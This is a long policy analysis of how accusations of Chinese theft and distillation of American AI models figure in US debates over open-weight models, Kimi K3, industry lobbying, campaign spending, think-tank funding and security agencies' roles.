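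The evidence that the theft claim in particular wins contracts is even weaker. The public documents on these deals show no official citing Chinese theft when choosing a supplier and no large purchase of services to protect model weights, though the redactions could hide such evidence. The Pentagon does consider security when it approves suppliers, as Anthropic's long vetting shows, but a company passes vetting by protecting its systems, not by warning the public about theft.

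The timing of Anthropic's own accusations is also hard to reconcile with the idea that such accusations win contracts. The company published its account of distillation by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on February 23, 2026, the day before Hegseth gave Amodei the ultimatum. Four days later, the president ordered the whole federal government to stop using its products.

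## How is Chinese theft used in the argument over open-weight models?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no one needs to steal them. The claim of Chinese theft therefore matters to whether companies should release open-weight models, and people on every side of that debate have used it. In 2024 the debate was mostly about Chinese users' access to American models, but by the summer of 2026 it had turned to a Chinese model that American businesses wanted to download.

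### Three arguments from theft

The oldest of the arguments is against release:

1. The Chinese government and Chinese firms want the best American models and cannot yet match them.
2. If a model is closed, they have to steal its weights, which is difficult and may fail.
3. If the developer publishes the weights, they can download them, and nobody can take them back.
4. What they gain this way outweighs the benefits of release to everyone else.

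The argument concludes that developers should keep the weights of their most capable models closed. Its third step is hard to dispute, but the second depends on how well companies guard their weights. The fourth depends on what the model can do, so the argument is much stronger for a model that can break into computer networks than for one that summarizes email.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected the second step in a July 2024 essay, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward":

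1. America's adversaries are good at espionage, and a model that fits on a thumb drive is fairly easy to steal.
2. Most technology companies are in no position to stop them.
3. China will therefore probably get the leading models even if they are closed.
4. Closing them would keep them from startups, universities and small businesses, and would slow American progress.

On this view, closing models has major drawbacks and provides very little protection. Zuckerberg was open about Meta's interest, writing that the company did not make its money by selling access to models.

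Zuckerberg's third step is a prediction, and the public record still contains no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. The later accusations of distillation also count against it, because Chinese firms would have had little reason to collect Claude's answers through tens of thousands of false accounts if they already had its weights. An intelligence service could still have stolen the weights and kept them to itself. His second step, that companies guard their weights badly, supports spending on security at least as well as it supports openness, because companies could guard them better.

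The third argument is about Chinese models:

1. Chinese developers built their open-weight models by distilling American ones through false accounts.
2. That is theft.
3. Governments should stop thieves from benefiting from what they steal.
4. Restricting the use of the released models would do that.

All three arguments assume that China takes American AI when it can, but the first is for closing American models, the second for opening them, and the third for restricting Chinese ones. The first two differ on how often a theft of weights would succeed. In the third, "theft" means copying a model's answers, which may not be theft in law. Someone can believe that Chinese firms distill Claude without having a view on whether spies could copy its weights.

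### What has changed since 2024

A week after Zuckerberg's essay, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, published a report on open-weight models. The agency examined how much danger these models add to that already posed by closed models and other technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act.

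That November, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Meta said this broke its terms of use and that a single outdated model was irrelevant to the competition with China. This confirmed that Chinese military researchers would use published American weights, but there was no sign that they had gained much. Days later, Meta made Llama available to US defense agencies and their contractors.

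Chinese companies have since taken the lead in open-weight models. This weakens the case for keeping American weights closed, because China gains little from an American model that is no better than its own. The case now applies mainly to models better than any in China. The Chinese lead also prompted officials to ask whether Americans should be using Chinese models.

The Trump administration had weighed restrictions on Chinese AI before Kimi K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI labs to the Entity List and drafted supply chain rules aimed at Chinese open models. The White House considered an order that would have made American companies liable for breaches involving Chinese models they hosted. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all these plans.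 *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than a hundred other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

### Kimi K3 and the accusation

On July 16, 2026, the Beijing startup Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3 and said it would publish the weights on July 27. The model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*.

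At first, prominent commentators did not focus on theft. David Sacks, an AI investor who still advised the White House informally, wrote the next day that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centers and a push for federal approval of new models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, argued that open-weight models discourage investment in frontier AI. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) quotes him as calling them "inherently decelerationist" and predicting that a world dominated by them would end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a public service. Stout, a critic of Ball's, replies that private companies built large businesses on Linux, the free operating system, without any such result. If customers will still pay for the best models, free models that trail them do little to threaten investment.

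On July 19 Sacks wrote that the closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". The next day Axios reported that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. An anonymous source told Axios that leading labs or their allies bring officials some idea for banning open-source models every three to five months. Axios did not name the labs.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then made theft the central issue. On July 21 he told Fox Business that the government would examine Chinese open models for stolen intellectual property and could impose sanctions, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) quotes him as saying that officials were "finding watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. A watermark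 here would be a pattern that a developer hides in a model's text and another model can pick up in training. Finding one would suggest that a Chinese model had learned from American outputs, but would not show whether the firm had used false accounts or collected text that other people had posted online.

On July 22, Michael Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable to build K3, using a "sophisticated internal platform" that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. He also accused it of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which US rules bar from sale to Chinese firms, and of using such chips in Thailand. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), he again made an exception for legitimate distillation. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. Hours later, Bessent wrote that "open source is not open season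 on American IP" and that sanctions and the Entity List were options.

In *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, Chow (2026) notes that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3, and that AI researchers disagreed about whether the timing allowed it. Anthropic had shut Fable 5 off for everyone from June 12 to July 1, so Moonshot could have queried it only before the shutdown or in the two weeks before it introduced K3. That seems too short to build a model from scratch but may be long enough for a late round of training. Kratsios's claim is plausible, since Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of distilling earlier Claude models, but nobody outside the government and the companies can check it.

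### The industry letter

On July 24, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share an open letter defending open weights. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, notes that the letter mentions neither China nor Moonshot, although it appeared a week after Moonshot released K3. The letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), argues that open models lower prices, free customers from dependence on a single supplier and give defenders the same tools as attackers. It acknowledges that nobody can recall weights after release.

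The signatories repeat Zuckerberg's argument from theft only briefly, when they say that closed models "can be breached". They defend distillation as a common technique at much greater length, but concede that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern and want targeted legal and commercial measures against them.

Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic the only frontier developer that had declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories on August 2. Microsoft reported more than 270 the next day and later closed the list. Despite the word "American" in the letter's title, signatories include France's Mistral, Germany's SAP and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo.

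### The reported lobbying and Amodei's reply

The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. OpenAI did so despite having signed the letter, according to the summary in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Another Times report, drawing on more than half a dozen current and former government and industry officials, said executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that the two companies would persuade the White House and lock in their market position. OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to go public. In The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, calls the dispute a "cage fight" mostly about money and market power.

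OpenAI told the Times that both open and closed models had a role, and it called for a national framework without explaining how one would work. Anthropic declined to comment. The Times is itself suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright.

Dario Amodei addressed the suspicion in a statement that Anthropic published on July 27. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. Banning American businesses from using Chinese models, he wrote, would protect American AI companies from competition but would not address either of his main fears. The first is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or repression. He thinks the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and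 security ministry. The second is that criminals or terrorists, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, will use capable models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

He proposed tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders. He argued that in biology, an attacker with a capable model might work quickly, while developing and distributing a defense takes years.

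Amodei's denial and the Times report can both be true. He denied seeking a ban on open-weight models as a category, while the reported lobbying was for restrictions on Chinese rivals. He also openly favored policies to deter companies from distillation. OpenAI could likewise sign a letter opposing broad limits and still press for action against particular Chinese firms.

Amodei's alternatives would help Anthropic commercially. Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would both slow its Chinese competitors. Mandatory tests could hurt open-weight developers in particular, because anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards. If regulators required safeguards that users could not remove, few capable open models would pass. He wrote that testing should settle whether open models pose more risk, and he cited research that might make them safer.

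He was less careful about attribution. He wrote that an authoritarian state was backing the distillation campaigns, although neither Anthropic's February account nor the security agencies' September advisory established this.

### What the companies stood to gain

| Company | Public position | Main commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Declined to sign; opposed a ban but wanted action on chips and distillation | Sells access to closed models |
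| OpenAI | Signed; wanted a national framework | Sells access to closed models, but also has an open one |
| Nvidia | Led the letter | Sells the chips that run open and closed models |
| Microsoft, Google and Amazon | Signed | Sell cloud services, including access to open models |
| Meta | Signed | Sells advertising and wants cheap, widely used AI |
| Replit | Signed | Builds a coding service on other companies' models |
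| Palantir and Scale AI | Signed | Sell software or data services that can work with many models |

Most of these positions match the companies' interests. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, explains that Nvidia could come to depend on customers who use open models if OpenAI and Anthropic switch to their own chips. Replit's president, Michele Catasta, told her that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which would lower Replit's costs.

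Some companies also had interests that favored a ban. Google and Amazon are large investors in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, so all three would have shared in the profits from a ban. Palantir and Scale had pressed for more Pentagon spending on AI to counter China, yet they signed a letter against restricting the kind of model in which China leads. Forlini suggests that OpenAI had a motive besides competition. The company had just had to work closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, and it may have feared giving officials more power over which models companies can offer.

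Chinese developers have an interest in keeping foreign users, and Chinese state media took their side. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) quoted experts who attributed the talk of a ban to American fear of losing a technological monopoly. That fear may partly explain the talk of a ban, but it doesn't rebut the accusation about false accounts.

### The retreat from a ban, and what Washington has done since

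According to the Times, the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had spent weeks debating options with Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. After the outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. Industry officials did not expect harsh measures before Xi Jinping's visit in September, so diplomacy may have mattered as much as the letter.

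In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) reported in mid-October that the US government had still not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. American businesses remained free to use the models.

The government has acted more narrowly. In late July, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and tools built on them. The order became public on October 19. TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* reports that the department cited software flaws and the risk that Chinese authorities could access data on DeepSeek's servers, but did not cite theft. The department relied on the 2018 supply chain law that the Pentagon had used against Anthropic. The concern about servers applies to DeepSeek's own app and online service. An agency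 that ran downloaded weights on its own computers would not need to send data to China, although the model itself could still have flaws.

The order named only DeepSeek and its affiliates, but China's commerce ministry described it as covering AI from Chinese companies generally, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry also objected to the sanctions in the Linwei Ding case, which Washington announced the same day. Those sanctions did rest on theft, but they applied to no leading developer of open models.

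In November the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules again, limiting the supply of chips to third-party data centers outside the United States (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The change addresses the kind of access that Kratsios had alleged in Thailand but does not cover published weights.

Congress is considering wider bans on government use. A House bill from October, the China FIREWALL Act, would stop federal agencies from buying AI models from "foreign entities of concern" or software built on those models. The Senate's version of the annual defense bill would bar the Pentagon from using models from a list of Chinese companies, or any model substantially derived from them. Zhou names ten of the companies. Five of them, including Tencent and Huawei, were not among the six that the security agencies accused of distillation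 in September, and StepFun, which was among the six, is not one of Zhou's ten. Senators would presumably have chosen a different list if they had meant the provision as a penalty for distillation.

### Would the accusation justify restricting the weights?

According to Kratsios, Moonshot lied to get access to Fable and used chips it had no right to use. Stout objects that neither act involves open weights, even if both accusations are true. Moonshot could have done both and kept K3 closed, and a company that developed its model honestly would do nothing wrong by publishing the weights.

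Still, governments sometimes act against the product of a theft as well as the thief. American trade law lets officials block imports made with stolen trade secrets. In 2011 a federal appeals court upheld such a ban on railway wheels from China, even though the theft had taken place there. Publishing K3's weights also arguably increases the harm to Anthropic, because every company that downloads the model can then compete with Anthropic or stop paying it.

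This is a good argument for some remedy, but it applies poorly to downloaded models. The rule about imports requires a stolen trade secret, and a model's answers may not qualify. In 2015 the same court held that the rule covers physical goods, not files sent electronically. A ban can stop a shipment of wheels at the border, but a published file would remain available to the rest of the world. The ban would fall mostly on American users who had no part in the fraud. Moonshot would lose few direct sales because the download is free, though it might lose paying customers for its online service.

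The available legal powers are also poorly suited to the task. Stout notes that the Entity List restricts what Americans may supply to a listed company but does not forbid them to download what the company publishes. Zhipu, now known as Z.AI, has been on the list since January 2025, and Americans can still download its models. The emergency powers law exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Rules on federal purchasing and cloud services would have a better chance in court because they govern transactions.

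Fedasiuk thinks Washington should sanction Chinese labs for industrial-scale fraud, not for distillation itself. This would penalize the company that lied. It would also require the government to prove what a particular company did, which officials can avoid by restricting every Chinese open model.

Stout wants the developers to do more, since they can see accounts, payments and patterns of queries long before any regulator can. He worries that shielding them from open competitors would give them less reason to improve their own security. In October Anthropic introduced new defenses, including limits on editing past conversations, a system to detect bulk extraction, and charges for some malicious requests. The company says these defenses cut the amount of reasoning distillers could extract by 90 to 99 percent.

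One independent report suggests that restricting distillation can slow Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in late November that Z.AI had missed the planned release date for its next flagship model, and an anonymous source attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. If the source is right, Z.AI had depended on the outputs of American models more than skeptics of the accusations supposed, and American developers slowed a Chinese competitor by controlling access to their own services, while Z.AI's published models remained free to download.

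## How do investors and think tanks promote competition with China?

Venture capitalists, foundations and research institutes also help make rivalry with China a theme of American AI policy. They pay for election campaigns, advertising and research, and some of their people move in and out of government. Most of the campaign money goes toward fighting regulation, while warnings about theft come mainly from think tanks.

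### Campaign committees

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. The largest in AI is Leading the Future, which Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched in August 2025. It has received $125 million from Brockman, his wife Anna, the firm, and its founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to federal filings cited in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026).

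The super PAC Leading the Future wants one set of national AI rules to override state laws. The industry argues that fifty different regimes would slow developers down and give China an edge, according to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026). Leading the Future used this argument against Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress who had co-written the state's RAISE Act on frontier model safety. The super PAC's heads said laws like his would "open the door for China to win the global race for AI leadership", TechCrunch reported in *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*.

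A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic has given $40 million to the nonprofit behind it, up from the original $20 million, on condition that the money not go to elections. Dario Amodei gave another $1 million. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores's race. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

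Few voters would have learned from the ads that AI or China was at stake. Koltai analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that ads from both networks often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future gave $20 million each to a committee aimed at Democratic voters and one aimed at Republicans. The first praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", and the second called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". The strategists presumably thought these messages would win more votes than a warning about China, which suggests that the China argument is meant mainly for lawmakers.

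The spending achieved little in November. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker showing that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate races. In South Carolina, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, who lost. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

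### Paid advertising

Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors. It planned to spend at least $10 million on ads by spring 2026, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). The first campaign asked Congress to override state laws, according to CNBC's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025).

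Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* estimates that Build American AI spent $500,000 to $600,000 on ads asking people to leave their contact details to help American AI "beat China" and keep jobs at home. The group then described the more than 500,000 people on its list as grassroots supporters. Many of them may well worry about China, but they signed up for a national standard whose contents the group had never spelled out. Brad Carson, who co-leads the rival Public First Action, called the list "vaporware".

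In May 2026, Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that Build American AI was paying social media influencers to promote American AI and present Chinese AI as a threat. Federal election rules do not require influencers to tell followers when a political group pays them, and the group's donors can stay anonymous, so viewers may be unable to find out who funded a video. A month later, People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) cited the story as evidence that the United States exaggerates the Chinese threat. People's Daily is the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, and the party has at least as much interest in dismissing the threat as Build American AI's donors have in promoting it.

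By August, Build American AI had about $50 million in cash but faced a more pressing problem, the public's dislike of data centers. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) describes the group's campaign, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The group still spoke of leading the world in AI, but mostly promised that construction would benefit local communities.

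The American Edge Project used China in the same way before chatbots were widely known. It is a nonprofit that Facebook, now Meta, helped start while Congress was considering new antitrust laws. Its first tax filing showed a single donation of $4 million, and Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* inferred from this that Facebook was the only funder. The next year's filing showed $34 million from an anonymous donor, which a person who worked with the group told CNBC was Facebook. The source of another $47.5 million in 2021–22 is unknown.

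Between February and June 2024, the group turned its advertising to AI regulation. Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* counted more than 150 ads, which cost $150,000 to $190,000 and reached at least six million people. One described AI regulation as "pro-China legislation", but the ads did not specify which bills the group opposed. Doug Kelly, the group's chief executive, replied that China had a $1.4 trillion plan to replace the United States as the world's technology leader, and that intelligence officials had long warned of the consequences.

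Kelly's concern, which may be sincere, is about being overtaken by China. The group's template letter to lawmakers said China was extending its lead in AI patents, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that China needs to steal.

### The campaign against SB 1047

Andreessen Horowitz also paid for the website that opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on AI safety testing. The firm argued in a letter to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would hold back innovation and investment and weaken America's position as the global leader in technology (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). It had hired one of Governor Gavin Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist, according to Lovely's *Lies and deception*, which is hostile to the firm and accuses it of repeatedly misdescribing the bill. Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His stated objection was that it singled out the largest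 and most expensive models whether or not people used them for anything risky, so there is no public sign that the argument about China persuaded him.

SB 1047 would also have made models harder to steal. It would have required developers to protect their most powerful models against unauthorized access, including by "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for skilled, well-funded hackers who often work for states. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, required large developers to describe similar protections. The slogans claiming that these bills would help China left out the security rules, which count against that claim. Opponents could still reasonably think that the rest of either bill would do more harm than those rules would do good.

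### Eric Schmidt's commission and its successor

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has used more of these channels than almost anyone else. In 2018 Mac Thornberry, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, appointed him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and he soon became its chair. Other members came from Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft. In its final report in 2021, the commission said that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans" and recommended $40 billion in federal spending on AI. It also recommended quintupling Pentagon spending on AI and tightening export controls on chipmaking equipment, Transformer reports.

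The commission's staff drafted legislation for its recommendations, and Congress copied parts of it word for word into defense bills. Schmidt said in 2021 that giving lawmakers a hundred pages "that they could just pass" had never occurred to him before.

In October 2022, CNBC reported that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission. His official biography didn't mention them. He had given the government a 38-page financial disclosure, but the government withheld all of it from the public, according to the privacy group EPIC. Walter Shaub, a former director of the US Office of Government Ethics, called the investments "absolutely a conflict of interest", though a legal one. CNBC found no indication that Schmidt had broken any rules, and his spokesperson said he had been in "full compliance on everything".

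Four days after the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt announced a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). The commission's executive director became its head, more than a dozen of the commission's staff joined, and Thornberry, who had by then left Congress, joined its board of advisors. A person close to Schmidt told CNBC that SCSP is a charity with "no relationship to any personal investment activities of Dr. Schmidt", and that it openly names its only funder, a foundation run by Schmidt and his wife.

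This separates the organizations, but not Schmidt's interests. A charity cannot pay him profits, but if Congress follows its advice to spend more on AI, companies he owns shares in may become more valuable. Shaub suggested publishing the investments or not making them while in office. When Schmidt testified for SCSP before the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party in May 2023, he disclosed on a form, *Witness Disclosure Requirement* (Schmidt, 2023), that he had "numerous investments". He also named several companies where he was a director, officer or advisor, including Rebellion Defense, which makes software for the military. He did not list the investments themselves.

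His investments also included Chinese companies. Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* found that in 2019 the foundation put nearly $17 million into a fund that feeds Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese investment firm with many AI holdings. The group presents this as inconsistent with his warnings about China. But the investment gave him a financial reason not to make those warnings, since an owner of Chinese AI shares stands to lose if Washington gets tougher on China. It probably had little influence on him either way, because the sum was less than 0.1% of a fortune that CNBC put at about $20 billion.

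The same investigation found emails in which Schmidt's private staff asked the commission's government employees to suggest people for him to meet about AI on a trip to China, "in a personal capacity". One employee agreed to help. I think this is more serious than the investment, because ethics rules forbid officials from using government staff for personal business. SCSP declined to comment to the group.

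In a 2021 article, Schmidt wrote that China had a "centrally-directed systematic plan" to extract AI knowledge from abroad. He listed espionage, talent recruitment and investment as methods, though the last two are often legal. He was arguing for closer partnerships between government and technology companies. That December, he also cited China in arguing against early regulation, saying it would be better to "wait until something bad happens".

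### Who pays the think tanks

Think tanks write about theft far more directly than the election committees do. SCSP's October 2026 report, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, cautions that its main figures are companies' allegations that nobody has independently verified. The America First Policy Institute, which former Trump officials founded, works on theft as part of a three-year AI program that it announced with a $10 million budget (America First Policy Institute, 2025). FDD, the think tank that welcomed the Ding verdict, says it takes no money from foreign governments, but it does not publish a full list of its donors. CSET and RAND, a large research institute that does much of its work for the government, have both received money from a foundation concerned about the risks of AI.

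The best-known study of this kind of funding comes from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors a less military foreign policy. The study, published in January 2025, found that large defense companies had given about $35 million since 2019 to the fifty leading American foreign policy think tanks. The Atlantic Council, the Center for a New American Security and the Center for Strategic and International Studies received the most. More than a third of the fifty disclosed nothing about their donors. The Quincy Institute has its own donors and policy goals, but anyone can check its figures against the think tanks' published donor lists.

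The study covers foreign policy in general, so it doesn't show how the money affected research on AI. A defense company's donations may change what a think tank writes, or the company may give to one that already agrees with it. Either way, the public hears more from researchers whose views suit donors.

Congress also affects what think tanks produce. Committees choose the subjects of their hearings and whom to invite, and researchers who testify get publicity, a place in the record and some influence on legislation. In April 2026 Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told the House China committee that China's shortages of capital, talent and chips meant it "must increasingly compete through illegitimate means", and described an escalating campaign "to steal and subvert American AI". He recommended new government offices for AI with the resources to carry out the president's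 plans.

Shortages give Chinese firms a motive to steal, but "must" is too strong because the firms have other options, such as making do with fewer chips. A hearing about how China steals will also tend to attract witnesses who think it does, but they do not have to exaggerate. Helen Toner's testimony to the Senate, for example, was cautious.

On the committee's disclosure form, witnesses report federal grants, foreign money, and any organizations they serve that have an interest in the subject, but they are not asked which private American donors fund their think tanks. A witness whose think tank depends on a single investor or weapons maker can therefore fill in the form truthfully without mentioning that donor.

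Think tanks defend their work by saying that they disclose their funders, reach their own conclusions, and use public sources. Disclosure is a fair defense for SCSP, which names its one funder, but a poor one for organizations that keep donors secret. Editorial independence is hard for outsiders to verify, and donors have no need to interfere if they choose an institute that already agrees with them. The use of public sources is the strongest defense, because readers can check the sources regardless of who funded the work. But much of the public evidence on distillation comes from Anthropic, so several think tanks that cite it may be relying on a single source.

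### Officials from investment firms

Several of the Trump administration's AI officials came from the same circle of investors. Transformer reports that David Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta and xAI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had been a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Vice President JD Vance had worked at one of Peter Thiel's investment firms, and Thiel gave $15 million to support his 2022 Senate campaign. Michael Kratsios also worked for Thiel before joining the first Trump administration. When that administration ended, he became a managing director at Scale AI, and he then returned to the White House.

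People from both parties move between government and industry. Tarun Chhabra worked at CSET, helped design President Biden's chip controls at the White House, and later joined Anthropic, which wants the controls tightened. Nothing suggests that he favored the controls to get the job, and Anthropic had an obvious reason to hire someone who already agreed with it.

These backgrounds do not predict what officials say about theft. Kratsios and Sacks had close ties to the same investors, but Kratsios responded to Kimi K3 by making accusations against Moonshot, while Sacks responded by arguing against regulation. The two officials have agreed on issues where those investors broadly agree, such as opposing state regulation. An official's background explains much less about their position on chip sales and Chinese models, where the investors' own interests conflict.

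### Investors who defend open weights

A simple account of Andreessen Horowitz's interests does not predict its positions well. The firm owns shares in OpenAI, which would gain from restrictions on Chinese rivals, and it invests in defense companies. Its lobbyists first listed the annual defense bill in 2023, according to *a16z spends $1.49M in Washington lobbying, while rivals mostly sit out*. From these facts alone, we would expect the firm to promote the theft claim and favor closed models.

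Marc Andreessen has made one of the most extreme claims about Chinese theft. In March 2024 he wrote on X that he assumed Chinese spies had fully penetrated America's AI labs and that China was getting "nightly downloads" of their research and code. He gave no evidence, and the later accusations of distillation make his claim less likely, for the same reason they count against Zuckerberg's similar argument. Yet Andreessen did not conclude that developers should close their models. In a 2023 essay he had called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI but also said that open-source AI should spread freely.

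The firm has a business reason to hold both views. Many of the startups it might invest in build products on open models, and Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, estimated in 2025 that about 80 percent of those startups were using Chinese models. Fear of China helps Andreessen Horowitz persuade lawmakers to override state regulation or buy more from defense startups. But if the same fear led Washington to ban Chinese open models, many of the startups using them would have to pay more for AI or rebuild their products.

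## What do security and intelligence agencies gain?

Marc Andreessen gave no evidence when he wrote that Chinese spies were downloading American AI research every night. Security agencies are in a better position to know, because they can intercept messages, run informants and question suspects. But they also have a stake in what they warn about. They compete for money, staff, legal authority, and access to companies' systems and data, and they want to avoid blame for thefts they might have stopped.

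### What the agencies have built around AI

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, announced an AI Security Center in 2023. Its director, Paul Nakasone, justified the center partly by citing theft. According to The Blaze's *NSA to launch AI security center to oversee development and integration*, he said adversaries had exploited American intellectual property for decades and would try to co-opt American advances in AI. The center is now called the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, and the agency defines its work as including protection from theft. The agency gives no budget for the center, and the NSA's own budget is classified. The government publishes one total for national intelligence, $76.5 billion in fiscal 2024.

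The NSA gained a good deal of authority in June 2026. An executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the agency's director the job of deciding, with a classified test, which models are good enough at hacking to need special handling. Developers may then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Three days after the order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told the NSA's center and several departments to help willing companies protect their models, including from distillation. They can share intelligence, help vet employees and improve security at data centers.

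In August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Access could mean using a company's service, running a model on government computers, or testing it for security. The NSA has its own uses for the models it offers to protect. It was already experimenting with Anthropic's Mythos to test the defenses of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

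Most of this expansion came from officials' alarm at what Mythos could do to computer networks, not from theft. The executive order mentions theft only once, in its statement of policy. The order forbids mandatory licensing, and Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck, quoted in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026), called voluntary review the "legal ceiling" unless Congress passes a new law.

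The order didn't bring new money either. It relies on existing appropriations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The report also warns that participating companies may face probing questions about how they design and train their models, and that federal systems holding those details could attract attackers. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA.

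The FBI investigates economic espionage, and staff in its 56 field offices brief companies on threats. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) lists the bureau among the agencies supposed to build closer relationships with AI developers. In 2020, then-director Christopher Wray said the FBI was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case about every ten hours. That figure partly measures the bureau's effort, since the FBI decides which cases to open.

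The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, has fared worse. In 2024 it warned repeatedly about Chinese hackers in American power, water and telephone systems. The Trump administration's 2026 budget proposal would still have cut $495 million and about a thousand jobs, nearly a third of the total, from CISA, and $545 million from the FBI. These proposed cuts suggest that warning about China does not reliably bring an agency money. In CISA's case, the president's anger over its work on election misinformation seems to have mattered more.

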